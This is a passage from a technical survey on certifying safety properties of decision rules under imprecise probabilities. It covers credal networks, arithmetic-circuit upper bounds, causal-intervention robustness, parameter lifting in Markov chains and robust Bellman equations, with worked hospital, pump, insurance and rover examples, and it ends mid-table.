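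Each network that ApproxLP visits belongs to the set, so the probability it returns never exceeds the true maximum. If the hospital's limit were 0.05, the value of 0.052 would disprove the claim that every allowed network meets the limit. If the limit were 0.054, the search would find no violation, although one exists. Such a search can therefore refute the claim but cannot certify it. Using more starting points makes a missed violation less likely but does not rule it out.

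On the 768 queries with exact answers, Wijk and colleagues found that ApproxLP's upper probabilities were too low by 0.052 on average. That error is larger than the hospital's strict limit, but the average may not apply to rare events because the queries were not specifically about them. ApproxLP took 0.38 seconds on average, not much less than the exact method, and also ran out of memory on the network with 70 variables. It is better suited to finding counterexamples and, within an exact method, to discarding regions early.

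### Conditional queries

Some safety properties concern only cases with certain evidence. A doctor might ask how likely s3 is in an untreated patient who tested positive. The rule withholds treatment from such a patient only if there are no symptoms, so the quantity to maximise is

P(s3, positive, no symptoms) / P(positive, no symptoms)

At the midpoints of the symptom ranges, with a prevalence of 0.05 for s3 and equal shares for s1 and s2, this is about 0.027. In the worst case, 10% of patients have s3 with a symptom rate of 0.4, and all the others have s2 with a symptom rate of 0.9. The numerator is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the patients with s2 add only 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045 to the denominator, so the ratio is 0.03/0.0345, or about 0.87. This doctor can therefore take little reassurance from a limit on the proportion of untreated severe cases among all patients.

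Optimising the numerator and the denominator separately can give an impossible probability. The lowest probability of a positive test without symptoms is 0.005, when every patient has s2. Dividing 0.03 by 0.005 gives 6, because the two numbers come from different networks.

The maximum still lies at a combination of extreme points. If we fix all rows but one and move that row along a straight line, the ratio of two linear functions rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, as long as the denominator is positive. To check a limit L, we can also avoid the ratio. The property holds in every allowed network exactly when

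max [P(bad event and evidence) − L × P(evidence)] ≤ 0

which is again the maximum of a multilinear polynomial. To compute the worst case itself, Cozman and Mauá (2020), in *Credal Networks*, use the Charnes–Cooper transformation. It multiplies both parts of the ratio by a new variable z and requires the denominator to equal 1, which leaves only the numerator to maximise.

If some allowed networks give the evidence a probability of zero, the answer also depends on the convention for handling those networks. The survey's method leaves them out. Under Walley's natural extension, the result is the whole interval from 0 to 1 whenever the lower probability of the evidence is zero.

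### Belief functions in credal chains

An approximation can support a certificate only if its bounds are conservative, meaning that they contain every probability the network allows. In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) tried to compute such bounds efficiently for chains, in which each variable's only parent is the previous variable. Their method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign probability to a set of values without dividing it among them.

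For the filter that is clogged in 10% to 20% of uses, the method assigns a mass of 0.1 to "clogged", 0.8 to "clean" and the remaining 0.1 to the set of both. For each set, it multiplies the lower fault probabilities of the set's members, then takes the average weighted by mass:

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.01) = 0.0383

The exact lower bound is 0.039, obtained by assigning the undivided mass of 0.1 to the value with the lower fault probability, 0.01. The approximate lower bound is too low here because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. A matching formula for the upper bound gives 0.117, compared with the exact value of 0.116. The resulting bounds form the interval for the next variable in the chain.

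When a variable has more than two values, several assignments of mass can match the same intervals, and some give unsafe bounds. In one of the paper's examples, a variable has four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. An assignment that matches these intervals gives a lower bound of 0.54 for a later event whose true lower probability is 0.52. The assignment implicitly excludes distributions that the intervals allow, such as those that give the first two values 0.3 each. Sangalli and colleagues prove that a particular standard assignment always gives safe bounds. For some intervals no such assignment exists, so the method must widen them first.

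For a chain of k variables with n values each, the standard method needs a number of operations proportional to kn³. The loss of precision depends strongly on n. In random chains of yes/no variables, the intervals were on average 19% wider than the exact ones after one step and about 40% wider after many. With five values per variable, they were about twice as wide as the exact ones. For variables with eight values, using linear programming to choose the assignment separately for each query reduced the excess width after one step from 60% to 32%.

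Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide for practical use, except with yes/no variables or the tailored assignments. Exact inference is tractable in these chains, so they could measure the approximation's error, but for the same reason the approximation is rarely needed there. They leave open whether it would be as precise in more complex graphs, where exact methods fail.

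## Guaranteed upper bounds from circuits

Wijk and colleagues developed a fast way to compute a bound that is never below the true worst case. The method works for any graph, including those with a decision function. They rewrite the network as a circuit and then drop the constraint that makes the exact problem hard.

### Arithmetic circuits

The probability of an event is a sum of products that can have exponentially many terms. Factoring shortens the sum, just as it turns ab + ac into a(b + c). An arithmetic circuit is a graph that represents the factored sum. Its internal nodes are additions and multiplications, and its leaves are parameters and indicators. Each value of each variable has an indicator, which equals 0 if that value contradicts the event and 1 otherwise. Evaluating the circuit from the leaves up to the top node, called the root, gives the event's probability in time proportional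 to the number of edges. Adnan Darwiche introduced these circuits for Bayesian networks in 2003.

In a chain of 20 yes/no variables, where each variable's only parent is the previous one, the full sum has 2²⁰ terms, or about a million. A circuit needs only 39 additions, one for the first variable and two for each of the others (one for each value of its parent). The circuit is this small because each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its parent, which lets many terms share the same part of the circuit.

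### Compiling the network and the decision function

Wang and colleagues compile the network and the decision function together into an arithmetic circuit. They encode the network as a Boolean formula whose solutions correspond to the complete outcomes, encode the decision function as a second formula, and join the two with "and". A standard compiler rewrites the result as a graph of "and" and "or" nodes in which the branches of an "or" contradict each other and the branches of an "and" share no variables. Replacing each "or" with an addition and each "and" with a multiplication gives the arithmetic circuit.

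Each addition then splits on one variable, with a different value on each branch. Wijk and colleagues also require the circuit to split on parents before children, so the values of a variable's parents are already fixed when the circuit splits on that variable, and the branches match the entries of a single table row. If the treatment circuit split on the test result before the strain, three rows of the test table would apply at the same addition, one for each strain.

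This ordering can make the circuit much larger. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on five standard networks, each compiled with a decision function:

| Network | Edges, any order | Edges, parents first | Compilation time, parents first |
|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | 0.17 million | 0.79 million | 4 s |
| child | 0.23 million | 1.0 million | 1 s |
| win95pts | 1.2 million | 52 million | 77 s |
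| hepar2 | 8.1 million | 123 million | 73 s |
| andes | 25 million | 61 million (order only partly enforced) | 778 s |

For andes, enforcing the full order took too much computation. In the worst case, compilation time and circuit size grow exponentially with the treewidth of the joint formula, though these circuits were far smaller than that worst case.

### Letting repeated rows vary separately

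In an arithmetic circuit, the entries of one table row may be leaves in distant parts of the graph, which makes the row's credal set awkward to enforce. Wijk and colleagues therefore convert the circuit into a sum-product network by removing the parameter leaves and writing each parameter as a weight on the corresponding branch of an addition. Each addition then holds one complete table row, whose credal set determines the allowed weights.

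At this stage, the circuit still gives the exact probability for any network in the set. But a row can appear at several additions, and all its copies must have the same weights, since the row describes a single unknown distribution. In the treatment circuit, the symptom row for s3 appears twice, once after a positive test and once after a negative one.

The relaxation lets each copy take any weights in the row's credal set, regardless of the other copies' weights. This turns the circuit into a credal sum-product network, a model that Denis Mauá and others introduced in 2017. Verification tools for Markov chains use a similar relaxation called parameter lifting.

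### Maximising from the leaves up

After the relaxation, a single pass through the circuit finds the maximum. At a multiplication, the algorithm multiplies the largest values found for the branches below. At an addition whose branches have largest values c₁ to cₖ, it solves

max (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ)

over all weights w₁ to wₖ in the row's credal set. The value at the root is the upper bound.

This pass gives the exact maximum of the relaxed problem. The branches of a multiplication involve different variables, so a choice in one does not restrict the choices in another. All values and weights are nonnegative, so raising a value lower in the circuit never reduces a value higher up. The algorithm can therefore make the lower choices first, without using information about the parts of the circuit above them.

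The bound can't be too low. Some network in the credal set makes the bad event most probable, and the relaxed problem allows every copy of each row to use that network's weights. With those weights, the circuit returns the network's exact probability of the bad event. The algorithm maximizes over all allowed choices, so its result is at least as high. Replacing every maximum with a minimum gives a guaranteed lower bound on the lower probability, which can refute a property.

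If the circuit has |S| edges and each local maximisation takes at most L steps, the pass takes time proportional to |S| × L. When the credal set consists of intervals, the local problem is easy because the algorithm can start each weight at its lower limit and then give the remaining probability to the branches with the highest values first. Other linear constraints may require a small linear program, although *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) shows that checking the extreme points can be faster.

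The number of combinations of extreme points, which was about 10⁴⁸ for the network with 160 uncertain rows, no longer matters. The circuit can still be exponentially large, so most of the difficulty is now in compiling it. An analyst can compile the network and decision function once, then reuse the circuit for other events and credal sets.

### The treatment example

Wijk and colleagues compile the treatment network in the order strain, test, symptoms, treatment. The bad event is an untreated patient with s3, so only the s3 branch contributes.

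After a positive test, the rule withholds treatment from patients without symptoms. The algorithm therefore picks the lowest symptom rate, 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.6. After a negative test, the rule withholds treatment from patients with symptoms, so the algorithm picks the highest rate, 0.8. The test's probabilities are exact, and the highest prevalence is 0.1, so the bound is

0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07

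The true worst case is 0.05, so the rule meets the limit of 0.06, but this bound is too loose to certify that. The bound is loose because the algorithm used symptom rates of both 0.4 and 0.8 for the same group of patients, which no single network in the set allows.

Splitting on symptoms before the test removes the excess. Wijk and colleagues do not work through this order, but the calculation follows from their method. The circuit now has one copy of the s3 symptom row, with a rate v, and two copies of the s3 test row. The test row has a single allowed value, so its copies cannot differ. The bound becomes

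0.1 × max [v × 0.5 + (1 − v) × 0.5] = 0.05

which is exact, and the check certifies the limit of 0.06.

### How variable order affects the bound

Wijk and colleagues prove exactly how loose the circuit's bound is for a given order of variables. The bound is the exact worst case of an enlarged network, which adds to the original an arrow from each variable to every later one that it does not already point to. Each row of the enlarged tables keeps the credal set of the original row it came from. In the treatment example, putting the test first adds an arrow from test to symptoms, so the symptom rate for s3 can be 0.4 after a positive test and 0.8 after a negative one.

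Trying several orders can therefore tighten the bound, although each new order requires compiling another circuit. Sometimes no order gives the exact answer. For example, when the hospital was also unsure about the test and allowed s3 patients a positive rate between 0.4 and 0.6, the true worst case was 0.056. By the same calculation as above, the circuit gives 0.072 with the test first and 0.060 with symptoms first.

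How far the bound exceeds the true worst case also depends on the event. For unnecessary treatment of patients with s1 or s2, the true worst case is 0.32, and the order with the test first gives a bound of 0.33. Nearly all s1 patients test positive and nearly all s2 patients test negative, so in each group one copy of the symptom row has a weight of only 0.05, and the symptom rate in that copy hardly affects the total.

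In the chain of 20 variables, the bound is exact for any event that fixes the values of some variables, because each table row needs only one addition. The circuit must repeat rows when a later part of the network depends on more than the current variable. In the treatment network, the decision function uses both the test and the symptoms, so the circuit must keep track of the test result while it handles the symptoms.

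An analyst can also reduce the excess by splitting an interval. If the hospital splits the symptom range for s3 into 0.4–0.6 and 0.6–0.8 and runs the test-first circuit on each half, both bounds are 0.06, which is just enough to certify the looser limit. With four equal pieces, the highest bound is 0.055. This works for a few important rows, but halving all 160 uncertain rows in a larger network would again produce too many cases to run.

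The looser bound also covers any dependence between test and symptoms that keeps the symptom rate for s3 between 0.4 and 0.8 after either test result. More generally, it is safe under epistemic irrelevance as well as under the strong extension, because the enlarged network allows every distribution that epistemic irrelevance allows. A hospital that doubts whether the network should omit an arrow between test and symptoms might therefore prefer 0.07 to 0.05. But 0.07 would not cover the earlier example in which the rule leaves 86% of s3 patients untreated, because the symptom rates there are 0.24 after a positive test and 0.96 after a negative one, both outside the range. At a prevalence of 0.1, the true probability in that example is 0.086.

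### Finding a bad network in the set

If the upper bound is above the limit, the property may fail or the bound may just be loose. Wijk and colleagues therefore use the circuit's choices to look for an actual network with a high probability of the bad event. For each row, they take the weights from one of its copies and use them for every copy, which gives an ordinary Bayesian network in the credal set. They then try the weights from other copies and keep any change that raises the probability.

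In the treatment example, the copies give symptom rates of 0.4 and 0.8, and either rate yields a lower bound of 0.05. The worst case therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.07, and at least one allowed network exceeds the strict limit of 0.04. If the two bounds are equal, the answer is exact. They may differ because the upper bound is loose or because the search is stuck at a local maximum.

### Robustness to causal interventions

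Wang and colleagues had earlier solved a special case for causal Bayesian networks, in which arrows point from cause to effect. They asked how badly a decision function can perform if people or circumstances change the mechanisms behind certain variables, which they call an intervention. A parametric intervention can replace the tables of the chosen variables with any other tables, while all other tables keep their exact values. A structural intervention can also change the parents of the chosen variables.

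Every row is therefore either exact or completely unknown. If a row is unknown, the upper bound puts all the weight on the branch with the highest value, so the algorithm replaces the sum with a maximum. The method of Wijk and colleagues gives the same result in these cases, but it also handles intervals and other credal sets.

A case study concerns an insurer that uses a customer's age, driving history and car model to predict whether a claim will have high medical costs. The insurer is most worried about customers whose predicted cost is low but whose actual cost is high. In the original network, these make up 2.5% of all customers. Structural interventions can increase this share:

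| What customers can change | Upper bound, high cost but predicted low | Upper bound, high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Car model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning inside the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

If customers can change their driving history, the classifier may miss every high-cost case. Wang and colleagues traced this to the classifier predicting a low cost whenever the recorded driving history is "none", regardless of the other inputs. Cushioning is not an input to the classifier, so changing cushioning can't affect the prediction, but it raises the number of missed cases by making expensive injuries more common. The insurer could fix the first problem by changing how the classifier uses driving history, but fixing the second would require information about cushioning.

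A simpler insurance example shows why a rough estimate of the worst case is not enough. The bad event is that a driver receives a low premium and has an accident, and its probability must not exceed 0.1. The probability reaches 0.126 in the worst case, when every driver takes a driving class, younger drivers buy budget cars and older drivers buy luxury cars. Adding up the estimated effects of changing each table separately gives only 0.086, and considering only interventions that give everyone the same car and the same class attendance gives 0.0635. Someone relying on either estimate would wrongly conclude that the rule meets the limit.

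Wang and colleagues also compared their upper bounds with the worst interventions they could find by search. The largest test on the insurance network allowed changes to 6 variables with 248 parameters, or about 10³⁶ interventions. The worst intervention found had a missed-case probability of 0.3275, and the guaranteed upper bound was 0.3433, a gap of 0.0158. Calculating either value took at most a few seconds. On win95pts, the gaps in two tests were 0 and 0.0028. On hepar2, the gap was 0 to the reported precision in all three tests.

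### Tests on credal networks

For general credal sets, Wijk and colleagues used CREPO, a public benchmark of randomly generated credal networks. Cabañas and Antonucci (2021) describe the networks as deliberately small so that exact answers would be quick to compute. Each network has at most ten variables, with two or three values per variable and two to six extreme points per credal set. The 960 queries mentioned earlier came from these networks, and the exact method could solve 768 of them.

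The table gives average differences in probability and average times. For queries without an exact answer, the differences are measured against the best upper bound found from 30 variable orders.

| Method | Difference from exact answer, 768 queries | Time | Difference from best upper bound, 192 queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 0 | 626 ms | Out of memory | – |
| Circuit upper bound, one order | +0.0018 | 2 ms | +0.0220 | 2 ms |
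| Circuit upper bound, 30 orders | +0.0015 | 209 ms | 0 (reference) | 231 ms |
| Lower bound from the circuit | −0.0432 | 46 ms | −0.0742 | 65 ms |
| ApproxLP | −0.0523 | 384 ms | −0.0529 | 1,154 ms |

The times exclude compilation, which took 6 ms for one order and 618 ms for thirty. Where exact answers exist, the upper bound is very close to them on average, even with a single order. Searching for a better order helps little on these queries but lowers the bound by 0.022 on the harder ones.

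The remaining error on the harder queries is unknown because there are no exact answers to compare with. ApproxLP always finds a network in the set, so the true maximum is at least as high as its result, and the best circuit bounds are at most 0.053 too high on average. Even the small average error of 0.0018 is 36 times the pump's limit of 0.00005, and the published averages do not show whether the error shrinks in proportion when the event is rare.

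The comparison with ApproxLP is also less certain than it looks. Cabañas and Antonucci report that ApproxLP had a root-mean-square error of only 0.0058 on their benchmark and ran 32 times as fast as the exact method. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average size of the errors, so the average of 0.0523 must reflect different queries, different software or a different error measure. This doesn't affect the circuit bound's guarantee or its comparison with exact answers.

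Cabañas and Antonucci also propose a faster version of credal variable elimination. Whenever a partial result has more extreme points than a chosen limit, it replaces the two closest points with their midpoint, and repeats this until the limit is met. With a limit of ten points, it had a root-mean-square error of 0.0011 and was 87 times as fast as the exact method. But midpoints lie inside the original set, so it can miss the worst case and therefore cannot certify a property.

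### A network with 70 variables

Wijk and colleagues' largest test used a decision function together with hepar2, the medical network on which the exact method and ApproxLP had run out of memory. They let every parameter move by up to 0.1 and averaged over 100 random queries. Compilation took 287 seconds, and each upper bound then took about 4 seconds.

The search for bad networks took 429 seconds, and its results were on average 0.092 below the upper bounds. This gap is larger than either of the hospital's limits, and the test does not show which of the two bounds is further from the truth. On the same network, Wang and colleagues found no gap when only a few variables could change and all other tables were exact. This suggests that the bounds are most useful when the uncertainty is concentrated in a few rows. A range of ±0.1 is also very wide for a rare event. If an alarm's estimated failure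 rate were 0.005, the range would allow a rate as high as 0.105.

Even so, handling 70 variables is a large advance on the early exact methods. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) put their limit at about 15 variables in polytrees and about 8 in more connected networks with three-valued variables. But the number of variables is only a rough measure of difficulty, because the circuit's size depends on how the variables are connected and on the decision function.

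### When the circuit is the model

The circuit bound is loose because it drops the Bayesian network's requirement that several additions share one row. If the analyst instead builds or learns a credal circuit whose additions have unrelated credal sets, there is no such requirement to drop, and the upward pass gives an exact answer for that model. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) uses this approach for circuits that combine probabilities with logical constraints. Its algorithm solves one linear program at each decision node.

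The weights of a learned circuit may not correspond to rows of a known table, though. A hospital can ask a specialist for the range of symptom rates among s3 patients, but it may be much harder to interpret a weight deep inside a learned circuit or to justify a range for it.

Passing bounds upwards through a circuit also works for other kinds of uncertainty. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) studies circuits over continuous variables whose parameters have exact values but whose integrals are too hard to compute. It bounds each integral above and below and combines these bounds from the leaves to the root. The resulting bounds are guaranteed, but making them tight takes many refinements, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of dimensions. These bounds cover only the error in calculating the integrals, so an analyst who is unsure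 of the parameters still needs a credal set for them.

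## Robust verification through Markov models

The treatment network describes one patient, and each of its variables takes a value only once. A pump that runs for months can return to the same condition many times, and we usually model such systems as Markov chains. We can also rewrite a Bayesian network as a Markov chain, so tools for uncertain Markov chains work on Bayesian networks too.

### Markov chains and reachability

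A Markov chain has a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there. A Markov decision process also has actions, and the action picked in each state determines the distribution over next states. A policy is a rule for picking actions.

Reachability is the probability that the system ever enters a given set of target states. In a Markov chain it is 1 for a target state and 0 for a state from which no path leads to a target. For any other state s,

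V(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This gives one linear equation per state. In a decision process, the highest reachability over all policies satisfies the same equation with a maximum over actions in front of the sum. Model checkers have handled models with hundreds of millions of states, as Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) note in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*.

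A parametric Markov chain has formulas such as x and 1 − x on its transitions instead of numbers. Researchers in this field call x a parameter, although one symbol may determine many table entries. Each choice of values for the symbols gives an ordinary Markov chain.

### From a Bayesian network to a Markov chain

*Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2021) translates a Bayesian network with symbols in its probability tables into a parametric Markov chain. The chain samples the variables one at a time, parents before children, using the table entries as transition probabilities. Each state records the value just sampled and any earlier values that the remaining variables depend directly on.

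In the treatment network, the chain can drop the strain from its state once it has drawn the test and the symptoms. The probability of an untreated severe case is 1 minus the probability that a run ever visits a state that contradicts this event, such as strain s1 or "treated". The number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of values the chain has to store at once.

Their main example is a farmer who tests a cow for pregnancy. The urine test misses 36% of pregnancies and the blood test misses 27%. If both tests are negative, the cow is still pregnant with a probability of about 0.45, and the farmer wants new tests that bring this error below 0.2. A prior probability of pregnancy of 0.87 reproduces these figures. The two tests are negative for 89.3% and 89.4% of cows that are not pregnant. If the new urine test misses a share p of pregnancies and the new blood test a share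 q, then

P(pregnant | both negative) = 0.87pq / (0.87pq + 0.13 × 0.893 × 0.894)

This is at most 0.2 when pq is at most about 0.0298. SamIam, an existing tool for analysing Bayesian networks, suggests changing only one test, by lowering either p to 0.110 or q to 0.083. Salmani and Katoen point out that smaller changes would work if both tests can improve. By the formula above, lowering each miss rate by 0.137 would be enough.

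The farmer's probability is conditional on two negative tests. To handle this, Salmani and Katoen send the chain back to its start whenever a test is positive, so it repeats until both tests are negative. The probability that the cow is then pregnant is an ordinary reachability probability. If f is the chance of reaching "pregnant, both negative" in one round and g is the chance of a restart, this probability is f/(1 − g), which equals the formula above.

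They built a tool on top of the model checker Storm and tested it on standard networks. It computed formulas for an event's probability with up to 380 symbols and searched for values that satisfy a given constraint in networks with up to 853 symbols. The new tool allows symbols in any number of tables and lets tables share them, whereas SamIam allows symbols in only one table at a time.

A search cannot provide certificates, so the figure of 853 does not apply to them. Salmani and Katoen also divided a whole range of settings into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which does provide certificates. Their example is alarm, a patient-monitoring network with two symbols that appear in 26 rows of three tables. The tool classified 99% of the range.

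### Parameter lifting

That division relies on parameter lifting, the method of Quatmann and colleagues. They introduce it with a biased coin whose probability of heads, x, lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The probability of tossing heads and then tails is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The maximum lies inside the interval rather than at an endpoint because x occurs twice in one product, which cannot happen in a Bayesian network whose rows are separate.

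Parameter lifting gives every state its own copy of x. The first toss can then use 0.6 and the second 0.3, which gives an upper bound of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The lower bound is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while the true minimum is 0.21. As with the circuit relaxation, the bounds are safe because the copies can still all take the same value.

After this step only the ends of each interval matter. To see why, take a state s and fix every parameter except one copy at s. A run from s either reaches the target before it returns to s, with probability f, or returns to s first, with probability g. The reachability V of the target from s therefore satisfies

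V = f + g × V, so V = f/(1 − g)

Both f and g are linear in the remaining parameter, so the maximum is at one end of the interval, as it is for conditional queries in a credal network.

The lifted chain treats each choice between the two ends as an action, which makes it a Markov decision process without symbols. A state whose transitions contain k symbols gets 2ᵏ actions. A standard model checker then finds the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the target. If the target is a bad state, these two values certify the property for the whole region, refute it or leave it undecided, just as lower and upper probabilities do. When the original system already has actions, the choice of parameters adds a second player, so the analyst has to solve a two-player game instead.

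### Splitting the region

If the limit lies between the two bounds, the analyst splits the region and checks each part. Splitting helps whether the region contains both good and bad settings or the bounds are loose.

In the pregnancy example, each miss rate affects only one state of the chain with restarts, so lifting loses no precision. The square where p and q are both at most 0.17 is safe, because 0.17² is below 0.0298, and the square where both are at least 0.2 is unsafe. Any rectangle crossed by the curve pq = 0.0298 is undecided, and splitting it leaves smaller and smaller undecided pieces along the curve.

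In the treatment example, lifting is loose for the same reason as the circuit if the chain draws the test before the symptoms. For an interval of rates of width w and a prevalence of at most 0.1, lifting gives the bound

0.1 × 0.5 × (1 + w) = 0.05 + 0.05w

The formula gives bounds of 0.07 for the whole symptom range, 0.06 for halves and 0.055 for quarters, the same as the circuit. Halving the intervals halves the bound's excess over the true worst case of 0.05.

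The hospital can also find out where the rule meets the strict limit of 0.04. The true boundary is a prevalence of 0.08 at every symptom rate. If the symptom interval is not split, lifting certifies prevalences up to 0.057 and refutes none. With four pieces, it certifies prevalences up to 0.073 and refutes those above 0.089, leaving 16% of the original range undecided. With thirteen equal pieces, less than 5% remains undecided.

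The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of symbols. In their experiments, Quatmann and colleagues aimed to classify 95% of the parameter space within an hour. For a model of an anonymity protocol with two symbols and 45 million states, they did this in 49 minutes using only 119 regions. A much smaller version took 6 seconds, compared with 34 minutes for an earlier method. But a model of a file-transfer protocol with four symbols and only 1,304 states needed over a million regions, and a version with about 21,000 states exceeded the time limit.

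A better translation can reduce the need for splitting. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) merges transitions that depend on the same symbol before lifting the chain, which leaves fewer copies of the symbol that can take different values. The method also replaces the decision process with an interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability may take any value in an interval. It can therefore handle arbitrary formulas on the transitions and regions in which some transitions have probability zero.

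### The robust Bellman equation

Intervals are also a natural model when the data come from a system that runs over time. Suppose a hospital checks a worn pump once a week. By the next check, one of three things has happened (the figures are invented):

| Condition at the next check | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Serviced | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Still worn | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Failed | 0.02 | 0.1 |

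The hospital wants a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the pump gets its service before it fails. For decision processes with this kind of uncertainty, the bound comes from the robust Bellman equation, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) × V(s′) ]

Here P(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions over the next state after action a in state s. The value is 1 in the goal states and 0 in states from which the goal cannot be reached. The inner minimum gives each action's value under its worst allowed distribution, and the outer maximum is the highest of these values.

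Suppose the current values are 1 for "serviced", 0 for "failed" and 0.5 for "worn". To find the minimum, start every probability at its lower limit, which uses up 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.62. Then give the remaining 0.38 to the states with the lowest values first. "Failed" takes 0.08, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.1. "Worn" takes the other 0.30 and reaches 0.6, and "serviced" stays at 0.3. The new value for "worn" is

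0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60

Repeating the step gives 0.66, then 0.696, and the values approach 0.75. The pump is therefore serviced in time with probability at least 0.75. Now suppose the hospital can also request an urgent service, with ranges of 0.6 to 0.9 for "serviced", 0 to 0.3 for "still worn" and 0.02 to 0.15 for "failed". The same calculation gives a probability of at least 0.8 if the hospital requests urgent service every week, so a robust policy does so.

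Stopping the repetition early can be unsafe. If the values start at 0 outside the target states, they approach the answer from below, which is safe for a lower bound on success but not for an upper bound on failure. If the hospital only waits for the regular service, the first three steps give a worst-case failure probability of 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196, but the answer is 0.25. Someone who stopped there would wrongly certify a limit of 0.2. One remedy is to test a slightly higher candidate, which is a valid upper bound if a step does not raise it. For example, 0.26 is valid because one step gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.256.

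### Rectangular uncertainty

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning the distribution at one state and action does not restrict the distribution at another. The separate rows of a credal network have the same property. If the rows are linked, the worst distribution for one state may be incompatible with the worst distribution for another, and finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general.

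Dropping the links is safe, as it was for linked rows in a credal network, but the resulting bound may be too pessimistic. For the coin, the bound is 0.42 instead of 0.25. The 0.42 bound is exact if an opponent can choose a new value of x before each toss.

Whether to treat a parameter as fixed or as open to such resetting depends on the system. A pump alarm's failure rate may be unknown but constant, whereas weather or staffing can reasonably be modeled as an opponent who resets the parameter. Treating a changing parameter as fixed is dangerous because the bound of 0.25 is false if someone can swap the coin between tosses. Confidence intervals from past records do not solve this, because records of a changing parameter mainly give its average over that period.

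When the uncertainty is rectangular and the event has no deadline, allowing the distribution to be reset each week does not change the bound. The worst distribution for the worn pump is the same every week, so the bound is 0.75 in both cases. With a deadline, the worst distribution can depend on how much time is left.

### Learning with shared parameters

Schnitzer and colleagues, whose method for pooling equal parameters appeared earlier, developed a way to use links between parameters that are related but not equal. Their example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is

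v₁ × θ₁ + v₂ × θ₂

The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the position, while the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown and stay fixed during a run. The usual method learns a separate interval for each transition probability. Schnitzer and colleagues turn each interval into a constraint on θ₁ and θ₂ and keep only the pairs that satisfy all the constraints.

As an invented example, suppose data from one position show that θ₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and data from another show that the average of θ₁ and θ₂ lies between 0.75 and 0.8. Then θ₁ + θ₂ lies between 1.5 and 1.6, so θ₂ must lie between 0.7 and 1. This gives the rover a range for positions that use only the second channel, even if it has never visited one.

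Their soundness theorem shows that the set of remaining parameter values keeps the guarantee of the original intervals, with the same δ and for every policy. The extra step requires no correction to δ because the true parameters satisfy every constraint derived from a correct interval.

The resulting set is usually not rectangular, since the same θ₁ and θ₂ affect many states. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge it in one of three ways, each of which keeps the guarantee:

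- **A separate choice for each state and action.** Each may use its own parameter values from the set. This gives the tightest bounds of the three, but the solver has to run a linear program for every state and action in each round, or list all corners of the set in advance.
- **An interval for each formula.** Two linear programs find the lowest and highest value of each distinct transition formula over the set. The result is an ordinary interval model, which is fast to solve.
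- **An interval for each parameter.** This needs only two linear programs per parameter, but it loses the links between parameters. In the rover example, the ranges for θ₁ and θ₂ alone would let their average be anything from 0.65 to 0.9, although the data put it between 0.75 and 0.8.

In the coin example, these steps recover some of the lost precision, but not all of it. Suppose one part of a system gives an interval of 0.4 to 0.7 for heads, and another gives 0.4 to 0.7 for tails. Used separately, the intervals allow heads followed by tails with a probability as high as 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Since the two probabilities must sum to one, the probability of heads, x, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. All three enlarged sets then give a maximum of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is still above the true worst case of 0.25.

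If a formula contains products of parameters, the constraints are no longer linear. The method then replaces each product xy with a new variable z and adds linear inequalities that the product must satisfy. For example, if x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, which gives

z ≥ b × x + a × y − a × b

The upper limits give three similar inequalities. Together they form a McCormick envelope, the tightest possible set of linear inequalities for a single product over a rectangle. The method then uses the inequalities to narrow the ranges of x and y, and repeats.

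Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the constraints. For example, if the intervals were 0.6 to 0.7 for heads and 0.5 to 0.6 for tails, the two probabilities would sum to at least 1.1. When the model is correct, the constraints conflict with probability at most δ, so a conflict is evidence against the assumed links. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend then returning to the original intervals. But those intervals may already rest on pooled counts, and if the pooling was wrong, they are unreliable too.

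A set that is nearly empty may be more dangerous. Suppose the intervals are 0.6 to 0.7 for heads and 0.39 to 0.5 for tails. Only values of x between 0.6 and 0.61 satisfy both, which looks like very precise knowledge. But if the intervals come from different coins, one with a true heads probability of 0.65 and the other with a true tails probability of 0.45, the set contains neither coin's true heads probability (0.65 and 0.55). Because the set isn't empty, the error can go unnoticed.

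### Results on the benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of each benchmark and built every model at a confidence level of 99.9%. They then computed lower and upper bounds on the performance of the policy that is best in the true system. These are the results for the largest version of five benchmarks, with a time limit of two hours:

| Benchmark and quantity | Pooled intervals only | Interval per parameter | Interval per formula | Separate choice per state and action |
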